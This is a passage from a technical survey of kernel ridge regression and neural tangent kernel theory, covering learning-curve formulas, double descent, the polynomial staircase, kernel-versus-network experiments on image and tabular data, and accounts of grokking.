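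They used the law to show that kernels need a very large number of examples to learn some simple targets. Suppose each input consists of d numbers that are each +1 or −1, with d odd, and the target is the product of all of them. For any kernel that treats all directions alike, the products of an odd number of inputs are eigenfunctions, and the learned fraction falls as the number of factors grows. There are 2^(d−1) such products, and the full product has the smallest learned fraction, so by the law that fraction is at most n/2^(d−1) with n examples. With 31 inputs and a million examples, the test error is at least 99.8% of the target's variance.

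### The threshold

To find the individual fractions, separate component i from the rest of the kernel matrix, K = K′ + μ_i u_i u_iᵀ. A standard formula for the inverse of such a sum gives

L_i = μ_i q/(1 + μ_i q), with q = u_iᵀ(K′ + nλI)⁻¹u_i.

The next step is an approximation. We treat the entries of u_i as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to K′. Then q is close to the trace of (K′ + nλI)⁻¹. This trace is almost the same for every i, because removing one component out of many barely changes it. Calling the trace 1/κ, we get

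L_i = μ_i/(μ_i + κ).

The number κ acts as a threshold. The kernel learns almost all of a component whose eigenvalue is far above κ, and almost nothing of one whose eigenvalue is far below it. To find κ, we use the sum of the fractions, which falls short of n by the trace of nλ(K + nλI)⁻¹, or nλ/κ. Therefore

n = Σ_i μ_i/(μ_i + κ) + nλ/κ.

The right side decreases as κ increases, so the equation has one solution, and the solution gets smaller with more examples. Multiplying both sides by κ/n shows that κ equals λ plus a positive term, so the threshold is always above the penalty.

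The fit also varies from one training set to another. Simon and colleagues found that the coefficient of φ_i has variance E·L_i²/n, where E is the test error. The test error is the error of the average fit plus the sum of these variances, and solving for E gives

E = (Σ_i (1 − L_i)² v_i² + s²) · n/(n − Σ_i L_i²),

where s² is the variance of the label noise. The last factor, the overfitting factor, is at least 1. It is also the test error when the labels are pure noise of variance 1.

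### A kernel with three eigenvalues

Take a kernel with one component of eigenvalue 1, 100 components of eigenvalue 0.01 and 10,000 components of eigenvalue 0.0001. Without a penalty, the equation for κ becomes

n = 1/(1 + κ) + 1/(0.01 + κ) + 1/(0.0001 + κ).

Suppose the target consists only of the middle group, with total variance 1, and the labels have noise of variance 0.1. The best possible test error is then 0.1, and always predicting zero gives an error of 1.1.

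| Examples n | κ | Learned fraction, 100 middle components | Learned fraction, 10,000 small components | Overfitting factor | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.38 | 0.006 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.13 |
| 5,000 | 0.00010 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

With 1,000 examples the kernel fits every noisy label exactly, yet its test error is only 0.13. About 909 of the 1,000 units of learning go to the small components, but each of these gets only 9% of a unit. The noise is therefore spread over thousands of components and has little effect on any prediction.

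Without the small components, the kernel would have only 101. With 100 examples, every learned fraction would be at least 0.99, and the overfitting factor would be about 100 instead of 1.19. This is the peak of double descent, the rise and second fall of test error around the interpolation threshold. The peak occurs when the number of examples is close to the number of components the kernel can use.

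In the last row, the error is rising towards another such peak at 10,101 examples, so five times as much data makes the error worse. A penalty fixes this. With 5,000 examples and λ = 0.0008, κ is back at 0.001 and the test error is 0.11.

In the first row, ten examples give a slightly higher error than predicting zero. Simon and colleagues showed that, without a penalty, the error on a component rises with the first few examples if its eigenvalue is below Σμ_i²/(2Σμ_i), which is 0.17 here. The target is then wrongly fitted with components that have larger eigenvalues.

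### From Sollich to tests on image data

Simon and colleagues trace the test-error formula to Peter Sollich's 2001 work on Gaussian processes. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, extended it to arbitrary targets, split the error into its components, and applied it to the neural tangent kernel. They derived it in two ways. The first follows how the fit changes as the training set grows by one example, approximating the average of a ratio by the ratio of the averages. The second uses the replica method from statistical physics. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, developed the replica calculation further.

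Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained by gradient descent as well as on kernels. With 30 inputs and targets made of polynomials of a single degree, the predicted curves matched the test errors of ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 10,000 units and of networks with 500 units per hidden layer. On 8,000 MNIST digits, the formula, the tangent kernel and a trained network agreed closely. Simon and colleagues found good agreement on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one of their tasks, it held for networks from infinite width down to 20 units.

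These predictions need information that a practitioner doesn't have. For MNIST, Bordelon and colleagues computed the eigenfunctions and the target's coefficients from all 8,000 labelled images, including the ones they used to measure the test error. The tests therefore show that the eigenvalues and coefficients determine the error, but not that the error can be forecast for a new task.

The theory also gives an estimate of the test error that uses only the training data. The training error is (λ/κ)² times the test error, and 1/κ is close to the trace of (K + nλI)⁻¹, which we can compute from the training inputs. Dividing the training error by (λ/κ)² then estimates the test error, a method statisticians call generalised cross-validation. The uncorrected training error is a poor guide. *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) reports that in high dimensions a kernel can fit its training data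 almost perfectly whatever its test error. The paper links overfitting mainly to how the target aligns with the kernel matrix's eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which noise dominates.

Simon and colleagues also used the formula to explain why networks trained for the same short time on data sets of different sizes often have almost the same test error. Training time corresponds to 1/λ, so a short run means a large λ, and κ is then close to λ for any n. The amount of data determines κ only when λ is small. They compared a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 to kernel ridge regression on two-class MNIST, and the curves for different n separated in much the same way. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because the data sets differ.

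### The polynomial staircase

The eigenfunctions are easy to describe when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the kernel depends only on x·y. This covers the random-feature and tangent kernels of fully connected networks with Gaussian weights. The eigenfunctions are then polynomials, grouped by degree, and all those of one degree share an eigenvalue. For 100 inputs, the products of distinct inputs number

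- 100 of degree one,
- 4,950 of degree two,
- 161,700 of degree three.

The exact counts are slightly higher because squares such as x₁² also contribute. For instance, there are 5,049 eigenfunctions of degree two. As in Winther's calculation, each eigenfunction of degree s has an eigenvalue of order 1/d^s, so by the threshold equation the kernel learns degree s once n is well above d^s. Dietrich, Opper and Sompolinsky had found such learning stages for support vector machines in 1999.

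Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved the rule without the approximation behind κ. Their theorem covers n between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), at least a small power of d away from either end, and has two parts.

- No weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, whatever the weights, can have a lower test error than the best polynomial of degree ℓ. This holds for any kernel of the type above.
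- Kernel ridge regression reaches that error, up to a vanishing difference, for every penalty from zero up to a fixed value, provided the kernel has enough strength at each degree up to ℓ.

The theorem holds for each target separately, whereas the older rates described the worst target in a class. As n grows, the test error falls in steps, one for each degree, and stays flat in between.

For example, let the target be a single ReLU unit, max(w·x, 0), with w·x of variance 1. About 73% of its variance is linear, 23% quadratic, none cubic and 3% of higher degree. With d = 100 and 1,000 examples, well above 100 and well below 4,950, the theorem suggests a test error of about 27% of the variance, falling to about 3% with 50,000 examples. The target x₁³ − 3x₁ is harder, because it has no linear or quadratic part when x₁ has variance 1. No kernel of this type does better than predicting zero until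 n approaches d³, although a trained hidden layer can learn some such targets from far fewer examples.

The test error also falls in steps as the width grows. With unlimited data, a random-feature network with m units between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) can represent only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree at most ℓ. Training the input weights in the tangent approximation raises the limit by one degree, because there are then md trainable weights instead of m. In simulations with input dimensions up to 100, random features did no better than a constant prediction on a quadratic target. Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured that when m and n are both finite, the smaller of the two determines the degree.

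Real images do not follow the rule because many of their pixels are strongly correlated, as Winther had pointed out for handwritten digits. Ghorbani and colleagues expected that if inputs lie near a lower-dimensional subspace, the dimension of that subspace could replace d.

### How leftover components act as a penalty

The staircase theorem allows a zero penalty and noisy labels at the same time. To see why, expand the kernel in powers of the inner product,

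k(x, y) = Σ_s c_s (x·y/d)^s.

If x has length √d, then x·x/d = 1. For two independent inputs, x·y/d is only about 1/√d in size, or 0.1 when d = 100, and its cube is about 0.001. In the kernel matrix, the high powers therefore contribute almost nothing off the diagonal, but c_s to every diagonal entry. The many small off-diagonal entries add up to a change in the eigenvalues of order √n/d^(s/2), which is small when n is well below d^s. For n proportional to d, the kernel matrix is approximately

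K ≈ c₁XXᵀ/d + γI, with γ = c₂ + c₃ + …,

apart from a constant, where the rows of X are the training inputs. El Karoui proved this in 2010. At a new input x, however, the similarities are close to c₁x·x_i/d, without the γ. So kernel regression with no penalty makes nearly the same predictions as linear ridge regression with the penalty γ.

*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* describes the resulting function as the sum of a smooth linear part, which learns the signal, and narrow spikes at the training inputs, which fit whatever remains, including the noise. The spikes have almost no effect at a typical new input. The three-eigenvalue example shows the same effect, because κ would be zero at 1,000 examples without the 10,000 small components.

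In low dimensions the spikes are wide enough to do harm. If the eigenvalues decay like i^(−α) with α > 1, replacing the sums by integrals shows that, without a penalty, the overfitting factor tends to α as n grows. Lavie and colleagues call such overfitting tempered, as opposed to benign, where the damage vanishes, or catastrophic, where the fit is useless. For the step kernel on an interval, α = 2, so the formula gives a test error of twice the noise variance. The earlier direct calculation gives 1.67 times the noise variance, including the noise in the new label, so the formula is about 20% too high. The error comes from the approximation behind κ, because in one dimension the eigenfunctions are waves whose values at the training inputs are strongly related. The approximation works better in high dimensions, where each kernel value combines many weakly related components.

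### The random-feature curve

A network with a finite number of random hidden units has a random kernel, so its test error depends on m as well as n. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated this error exactly in a limit where m, n and d grow while m/d and n/d stay fixed. The inputs and the input weights are uniform on spheres, and the target is a linear function plus a random nonlinear part. Only the output weights are trained, with an ℓ2 penalty. Their formula is explicit but long, and depends on the ratios, the noise, the penalty, and a few averages of the activation.

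With a vanishing penalty, the test error has the following shape.

- When m is close to n, it grows without bound, even if the labels have no noise.
- Beyond that point it falls steadily as the width grows.
- At any fixed penalty, the lowest error in their plots occurs at the largest width.

The peak occurs because the smallest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix K_m are near zero when m ≈ n, so an exact fit needs very large output weights. Adding units raises these eigenvalues towards the leftover penalty γ. In earlier exact theories of linear regression, the peak came only from the sensitivity of the fit to noise. Here the error of the average fit also peaks, which matters because many machine-learning tasks have almost no label noise. With the best penalty at each width, the peak disappears and the error falls steadily as width grows.

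In this limit the network learns only the linear part of the target, as the staircase theorem implies, and the nonlinear part behaves like noise. Mei and Montanari checked this with 100-dimensional inputs and 300 examples. They compared the target x₁ with noise of variance 0.5 to two noise-free targets in which a quadratic term of variance 0.5 replaced the noise. All three error curves were very close to each other and to the formula.

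They also determined when the widest network needs no penalty. Let ρ be the variance of the target's linear part divided by the variance of everything else, that is, the nonlinear part and the noise. If ρ is above a critical value, the best penalty is zero, and below it the best penalty is positive. Their expression for the critical value simplifies to

μ_lin²/μ_rest²,

where μ_lin² and μ_rest² are the variances of the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation when its input is standard normal. For the ReLU these are 0.25 and 0.091, so the critical value is 2.75.

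The leftover penalty explains this value. Apart from a constant, the kernel matrix of a very wide ReLU network is about 0.25·XXᵀ/d + 0.091·I, where the second term is the leftover penalty. For a linear target, the best total penalty with this kernel is 0.25/ρ. If ρ = 5, the best total is 0.05. The leftover penalty already exceeds this, so any explicit penalty increases the test error. If ρ = 2, the best total is 0.125, so the best nλ is the remaining 0.034.

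### Depth makes no difference to ReLU kernels

The threshold equation depends on the network only through the eigenvalues of its kernel. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) shows that, for fully connected ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere, adding hidden layers doesn't change how fast these eigenvalues decay. At high degree s, they decay like s^(−d−2) for the random-feature kernel and like s^(−d) for the tangent kernel, whatever the number of layers. Kernels with the same decay have the same RKHS, so depth adds no new functions.

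The decay depends only on the shape of the kernel near identical inputs. Scale the ReLU kernel so that k(x, x) = 1, and let t be 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two inputs. For small t, one hidden layer gives

1 − t + ct^(3/2), with c ≈ 0.30.

Adding a layer applies the same function to its own output, which replaces t by t − ct^(3/2) and gives 1 − t + 2ct^(3/2). Depth therefore changes the coefficient but not the power 3/2, which sets how fast the eigenvalues decay. The tangent kernel has a power of 1/2 at every depth, as does the Laplacian kernel, so the two have the same RKHS on the sphere. This supports Belkin's suspicion that Laplacian kernels and ReLU networks favour similar functions. One hidden layer without offsets is a partial exception, since its eigenvalues vanish at every other high degree. Adding an offset to the tangent kernel removes these zeros.

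Bietti and Bach compared the kernels on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, with 50,000 training images each. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Hidden layers | MNIST, random-feature | MNIST, tangent | Fashion-MNIST, random-feature | Fashion-MNIST, tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.60 | 98.49 | 90.75 | 90.65 |
| 2 | 98.67 | 98.53 | 90.87 | 90.62 |
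| 3 | 98.66 | 98.49 | 90.89 | 90.55 |
| 4 | 98.65 | 98.46 | 90.88 | 90.50 |

The differences between depths are at most 0.15 points. With a limited number of random units, depth can even hurt. On a smooth synthetic target with √n units, one random ReLU layer did better than two, despite having fewer weights. The staircase theorem also applies to these deep kernels, so depth does not help them overcome the limit it sets.

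The result does not cover step units, for which the power halves with each extra layer. Deeper kernels therefore have a larger RKHS, although gradient descent cannot train the hidden layers of such a network. Nor does it cover convolutional kernels, which compare small image patches and may also benefit from depth. Bietti and Bach concluded that the kernel view cannot explain why depth helps fully connected networks.

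### Formulas for finite dimensions, and diffusion models

*A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024) bounds the error of the spectral formula at finite n. The bounds do not depend on the dimension of the features, which may be infinite, and they are relative to the test error, so the formula stays accurate when the test error is very small. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (2024) gives the same kind of bounds for random features, and its formula includes Mei and Montanari's as a special case.

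*Large Dimensional Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) treats kernels that are products of simpler kernels. For sufficiently smooth targets, it shows that the error has the same order as

(s²/n) Σ_i (μ_i/(μ_i + λ))² + Σ_i (λv_i/(μ_i + λ))².

This is the spectral formula with λ in place of κ and without the overfitting factor. It is a good approximation when the penalty is large enough to make up most of the threshold. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) derives sharp learning curves for inputs whose variance falls as a power law across directions. Such inputs are closer to real data than inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

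Theorists have also applied the method to diffusion models, which generate images and other data by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. In training, we add noise to the examples and fit a function that predicts the added noise from the noisy version. This is a regression problem, and *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (2025) computes its learning curves for random features. A perfect fit would be useless, because the model would only reproduce its training examples.

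*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* analyses the case of lazy training with n proportional to d. It finds three phases.

1. After a training time of order d, the learned function is linear and generalises.
2. Later, narrow bumps around the training examples bring the training error close to zero. Away from the examples, the function loses what it had learned about the covariance of the data and treats every input as pure noise.
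3. Only much later does it memorise the examples.

Diffusion training uses many noisy copies of each example, and the leftover part of the kernel averages the function over these copies instead of acting as a ridge penalty, as it does in ordinary regression. Fitting the training data is therefore harmful, even though the model does not yet copy its examples at that stage. Whenever we stop training in the linear phase or the overfitting phase, the generated data are Gaussian. A lazily trained diffusion model with this much data can therefore reproduce at most the covariance of its training images, just as kernel regression learns at most the linear part of its target.

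## From 2020: trained networks measured against their kernels

The spectral formula predicts the test error of a kernel, and it applies to a network only as far as the network behaves like that kernel. To test this directly, several groups from about 2019 trained networks in full on real data, solved kernel regression for the same architectures on the same data, and compared the test errors. The kernels had lower error more often than experiments with artificial targets had suggested, mostly against fully connected networks and with small training sets.

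### Fully connected networks on CIFAR-10

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, trained networks with three layers of 2,048 ReLU units on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used squared error, small gradient steps and no penalty, and stopped once the networks fitted almost all the training images. For the infinite-width versions, they solved kernel ridge regression exactly and chose the penalty using 5,000 other images. The random-feature kernel of a deep network corresponds to training only its last layer.

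| Fully connected model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network | 47.8% |
| One network, with its starting output subtracted | 53.2% |
| One network with weight decay, larger steps and early stopping | 55.3% |
| Average of 64 networks | 58.1% |
| Tangent kernel | 58.1% |
| Random-feature kernel | 58.6% |

A single network was ten percentage points less accurate than its kernel. Subtracting its random starting output f₀ closed about half of the gap, and averaging 64 networks with different random starts closed the rest. The single network's extra error is therefore mostly random variation between training runs. The averaged network and the kernel are equally accurate, but they may not compute the same function.

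The random-feature kernel usually did slightly better than the tangent kernel, as it did in Bietti and Bach's MNIST tests, and it needs about half the memory and computation. Adding the hidden weights' contribution to a fixed kernel did not improve the results here.

The label encoding can affect the network's accuracy but not the kernel's. Lee and colleagues used 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the other nine. Kernel predictions are linear in the labels, so subtracting 0.1 from every label shifts all ten outputs by the same amount, and the kernel still chooses the same class. The predictions of a network trained in full are not linear in the labels. With squared error, the kernel solution is exact, but networks did slightly better with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

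The networks outperformed the kernels when the training images included randomly flipped and shifted copies. Combined with weight decay, a larger learning rate and early stopping, this brought the fully connected networks to 67.4% or 69.4% accuracy, depending on how Lee and colleagues scaled the weights. The best kernel reached 62.4%. Kernels could not use as many copies, because the computation needed to fit one to n images grows as n³. Lee and colleagues instead averaged 50 kernel predictors, each fitted to one altered version of the training set. The gap reflects this computational limit as well as any advantage of learned features.

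Lee and colleagues' fully connected networks also improved steadily with width, whereas Pleiss and Cunningham had found that penalised networks did best on the same images at a width of around 500. A likely reason is that Lee and colleagues chose the penalty strength on validation data and could set it to zero.

### Convolution and conditioning

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The networks in this comparison had eight layers of 512 filters, and many ended with pooling, which averages each filter's output over the whole image. A pooled network reached 80.3% accuracy, and its tangent kernel reached 77.0%. Whitening the images first, which reduces correlations between pixels, raised the network to 84.9% and the kernel to 83.2%. The kernel's gain of 6.2 points was larger than the original 3.3-point gap between it and the network, so a comparison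 that uses only one choice of preprocessing can mislead.

Without pooling, the kernel at first scored 66.8% and the network 60.7%. Weight decay, larger steps and early stopping together raised the network to 77.5%. All three move the network away from the conditions under which it matches the kernel. In the infinite-width limit, a convolutional kernel without pooling gains nothing from sharing filters across positions. Lee and colleagues conjectured that a network can benefit from this sharing only far from the kernel regime.

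They also trained the linear approximation of a pooled network by gradient descent. After more than ten million steps it still misclassified over 10% of the training images, and its test accuracy was about 70%, compared with 77% for the exact solution with the infinite-width kernel. Training is slow because the eigenvalues of a pooled kernel are very unequal. Poor results from a lazily trained network can therefore come from unfinished training. This probably explains part of the large gap that Chizat and colleagues measured, because their lazy networks had not fitted the training images either.

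### Small tabular data sets

Kernel methods take little computation when there are few examples. Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, compared kernels with networks on 90 classification tasks from the UCI collection, a standard archive of mostly tabular data. The tasks had 10 to 5,000 examples, with a median of 583, and 3 to 262 inputs. The networks had one to five layers of 512 units.

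| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tangent kernel | 81.95% |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 81.56% |
| Gaussian kernel | 81.03% |
| Network, weights scaled as in the tangent-kernel theory | 81.02% |
| Network, standard starting weights | 80.88% |

The kernel beat the theory-scaled network on 52 tasks and lost on 25, but the two were never more than five points apart. On some tasks, either of them differed from the random forest by as much as 20 points. So for data sets of this size, the tangent kernel describes the network's behaviour well. Arora and colleagues suspected that the kernel's small advantage comes from its lower variance.

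The design favours the kernel. Arora and colleagues used the kernel in a support vector machine, tried 105 combinations of settings for it, and tuned a penalty. For the network, they tried 20 combinations, used no penalty, and trained for 2,000 passes through the data, although training loss reached zero in under 100. Unlike kernel ridge regression, a support vector machine is not known to match any infinitely wide network. Because they chose the depth separately for each task, the averages are not specific to networks with one hidden layer. *Weighted Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) reports a larger kernel advantage on ten UCI tasks, against five-layer networks of width 1,024.

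Arora and colleagues also used small random subsets of CIFAR-10 to compare a 14-layer convolutional kernel with ResNet-34, a standard deep network. With 320 images, the kernel's accuracy was 36.6% and the network's 33.2%. With 1,280 images, the network was slightly ahead, 49.1% to 48.9%. On the full data set, earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that convolutional kernels' error rates were 6 to 8 percentage points higher than those of the matching networks.

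### One network, lazy or not

A network and a kernel differ in many ways, including how we fit and tune them. To avoid this problem, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, changed only the number α in the predictor α(f(x) − f₀(x)), with f scaled by 1/√m. Training is lazy at large α, and the features change once α√m falls to order 1, as Chizat and colleagues had argued for one hidden layer. Geiger and colleagues varied α over eleven orders of magnitude and averaged over 10 to 20 random starts. At large α, the test error settled at the value for the frozen tangent kernel.

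Most of their networks were fully connected with three hidden layers, and had 10,000 training examples and two classes.

| Network | Data | Regime with lower test error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, handwritten letters, CIFAR-10 | Lazy training |
| Fully connected | MNIST, reduced to its 10 main directions of variation | Feature learning, narrowly |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Feature learning |
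| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | Unclear |

So feature learning does not always reduce the test error. It did on Chizat and colleagues' artificial target, but fully connected networks on ordinary images generally had a lower test error when they kept their initial features. Geiger and colleagues had split the ten original image classes into two arbitrary groups, and they noted that meaningful categories might give a different result.

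The runs also help explain why wider networks do better. In both regimes, the variance of the output between random starts fell as 1/m. When the outputs of 20 networks were averaged, the test error hardly depended on width, so extra width mainly reduced random variation. Lee and colleagues found the same by averaging. Widening a network at fixed α also pushes it towards lazy training, because α√m grows. If feature learning works better for a task, the averaged network can therefore do best at a finite width.

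### Noise added to image inputs

Why do fixed kernels do so well on images, when they do so badly on targets that depend on a few directions? Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, proposed that in images the informative directions are also the ones along which the inputs vary most. In their model, the target depends on d₀ of the d directions of the input, and the input's variance along each of these is r² times its variance along the others. They proved that for kernel ridge regression the staircase rule then holds with the effective dimension

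d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

in place of d. Learning the degree-s part of the target takes on the order of d_eff^s examples. For d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, the numbers for a quadratic target are as follows.

| Variance ratio r² | Effective dimension | Examples, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,000,000 |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 |
| 64 | 16 | 256 |

In the last row, the kernel does as well as if it had been given the 16 directions that matter. A network can learn these directions by changing its input weights, so the smallest error that any choice of its weights can give does not depend on r².

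Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, with all 60,000 training images and ten classes. The network had one hidden layer of 4,096 ReLU units, and the random-feature model had 321,126 units, to give it a similar number of trainable weights. On the original images, the network, both linear approximations of it and the infinite-width kernels had comparable accuracy. They then added noise to the high-frequency part of every training and test image, which carries fine detail. As the noise increased, the kernels and the linear approximations lost accuracy rapidly, while the network lost much less.

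A second experiment changed the target instead, replacing the low-frequency part of each image with Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance, so that the labels could depend only on the remaining high-frequency detail. The tangent kernel again lost accuracy much faster than networks with one or two hidden layers, and an experiment with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 gave the same result.

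Only the images change between the runs of each method, so the change in the images causes the change in performance. The size of the effect on natural data is harder to judge, since few real images have noise only at high frequencies. Anyone who knew where the noise was could also filter it out before computing the kernel, but the network has the advantage of learning the filter from the labels. The theory is also incomplete for the network, whose test error on artificial data rose when r² fell, though by less than the kernel's. Ghorbani and colleagues had no explanation for this.

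### How fast the error falls with more data

A comparison at a single sample size can miss a difference in how fast the error falls with more data. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a related study of a convolutional network on MNIST, the test error fell like n^(−1/3) for lazy training and n^(−1/2) for feature learning, where n is the number of training examples. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many examples with lazy training and four times as many with feature learning. A kernel that beats the trained network on a few hundred examples can thus do worse than the network on many thousands, as it did in Arora and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10.

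Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found realistic settings on natural data where finite networks had significantly better data-scaling exponents than their tangent kernels, both the infinite-width kernel and the finite network's own kernel at the start of training. The gap in such settings grows with the data, so adding a fixed correction of a few percentage points would not make the kernel's prediction accurate. This also limits how far we can extrapolate from the kernel wins above, most of which come from 10,000 examples or fewer.

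### The kernel after training

We can compute a network's tangent kernel at any point in training. In the feature-learning runs of Geiger and colleagues, the kernel's relative change scaled as (α√m)^(−1.3), so reducing α tenfold multiplied the change by about 20. Vyas and colleagues found that the kernel keeps changing through most of training, whereas some earlier work had suggested that it settles after a few passes through the data.

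Geiger and colleagues also used the tangent kernel from the end of training for ordinary kernel learning, and the test error was essentially the same as the network's. In that case, the features the network learned account for its performance, and a kernel method can use them just as well. But this kernel already depends on the labels, so the result does not show how to find it without training the network.

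Vyas and colleagues tried a version that needs less compute. They trained the network on a fixed number of examples, froze its kernel and then fitted the kernel to more data. The kernel's exponent did not reach the network's. The two results are compatible, because Geiger and colleagues took their kernel from a network trained on the whole training set. Together, the results suggest that a network keeps improving its features as it is trained on more data.

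For a fixed kernel, we can estimate the test error without a test set by leaving out one example at a time, fitting the rest, and checking the prediction for the missing one. A formula from the 1970s gives the result of all n refits from a single fit. The error on example i when we leave it out is

(y_i − f(x_i))/(1 − A_ii), with A = K(K + nλI)⁻¹,

where f is the fit to all the examples. In the earlier two-point example with nλ = 0.05, the fit at x = 0.5 is 0.833, its error is 0.167 and A_ii is 0.885, so the formula gives 1.45. Refitting by hand with only the other point predicts −0.45 at x = 0.5, where the label is 1, and the error is again 1.45. Generalised cross-validation replaces each A_ii by the average of all of them.

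*Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error* (Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2022) extended the formula to classification accuracy and to fits without a penalty. In the kernel regime, the estimate tracked the true test error, including with random labels and during double descent. It also predicted how well practical networks performed after transfer to a new task. The formula assumes that the kernel does not depend on the labels. It would probably be too optimistic for a kernel taken after training, because the left-out label has already influenced that kernel.

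A theorem from 2026 handles this dependence. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, consider a network at a local minimum of the squared error plus an ℓ2 penalty on all the weights. They replace one noisy label with a fresh draw and ask how much the predictions change. For Gaussian noise of variance s², the average squared change is at most

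4s²D/n,

where D is an effective dimension of the trained network. If the network is nearly linear in its weights around the minimum, D is Σ_i (μ_i/(μ_i + λ))², where μ_i are the eigenvalues of K/n for the tangent kernel after training. This is the quantity that controls overfitting in kernel ridge regression, computed from the learned kernel instead of the initial one. With 10,000 examples, s² = 0.1 and D = 100, the bound is 0.004.

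D is small if training has grouped the examples' features into a few tight clusters, however many weights the network has. In a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, two inputs have similar features if they activate the same hidden units and are close enough together. In experiments on artificial and benchmark data, Kharel and colleagues found that training compressed the features and that their bound agreed with the observed gaps between training and test error. However, their test error uses new labels at the training inputs, so the theorem covers fitting noise but not prediction at new inputs. It also assumes that the chosen minimum responds smoothly to small changes in the labels.

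### Delayed generalisation

Sometimes a network fits its training data early, predicts badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. This is called grokking. The standard example is modular addition, where the network learns to compute the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p, training on only some of the p² possible pairs (a, b). In 2023, Kumar and others explained grokking as a late move out of the kernel regime. On their account, the network first fits the examples with nearly fixed features that do not generalise, and generalises once its features change. They supported this by scaling the network's output by a factor α, where a larger α keeps the network in the kernel regime for longer.

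Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, dispute that this explanation carries over to transformers, because the effect of α depends on how the learning rate is set. With squared error and plain gradient descent, scaling the output by α speeds up learning by α², so experimenters divide the learning rate by α² to compensate. Singh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 with the cross-entropy loss and AdamW, an optimiser whose step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient. With AdamW, the correction simply makes the steps smaller. A larger α delayed generalisation when they applied this correction, but a smaller α delayed it when they kept the learning rate constant.

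Singh and colleagues also found that the features changed continuously during training instead of staying frozen until the late improvement. The position of a normalisation step inside the transformer strongly affected the time to generalise, although the variants they compared ended with the same kind of periodic solution. They conclude that a switch from lazy training cannot explain the delay in their transformers, which learned features for most of training. Their objection does not apply to experiments with squared error and plain gradient descent, where the learning-rate correction is appropriate.

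*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), keeps the two-stage account and refines it for networks with one hidden layer and the activation u². It compares solutions by the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. This volume shrinks like a power of ε, and the exponent measures the solution's complexity. For a bowl-shaped minimum in ten weights the exponent is 5, so halving ε divides the volume by 32. A smaller exponent means a larger region of nearly equivalent weights, and a Bayesian posterior favours such regions when there is enough data.

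For a generic solution with K hidden units, 2p inputs and p outputs, the exponent is K(3p − 1)/2, provided K is not too large. With p = 11 and ten hidden units, the exponent is 160, but it is 80 for a solution that uses only five distinct units, under the same conditions. Cullen and colleagues derived separate formulas for the early, kernel-like solutions and the late, feature-learning ones, and identified grokking with a move from a memorising solution with a higher exponent to a generalising one with a lower exponent. In their experiments, estimates of the exponent tracked the onset of generalisation. The theory predicts which solution the posterior favours, but not when gradient descent will reach it, so the evidence on timing is only a correlation.

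Cullen and colleagues also cite work from 2024 that found similar delays in linear regression and Gaussian processes. Linear regression has fixed features, so delayed generalisation does not always require leaving the kernel regime.

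## 2019 to 2026: tasks that a trained hidden layer learns and fixed features cannot

Experiments on real data do not settle how much a network gains from training its input weights, because the answer changes with the data set, the preprocessing and the sample size. Theorists have therefore looked for tasks on which they can prove that a trained hidden layer does better than fixed features. Such a proof has to show that no reasonable number of fixed features can fit the target, and that gradient descent on the hidden layer can learn it.

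### A single ReLU unit

In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) proved a lower bound for weighted sums of m features that do not depend on the target. The target is a simple nonlinear function, one ReLU unit max(w*·x + b*, 0) with standard normal inputs.

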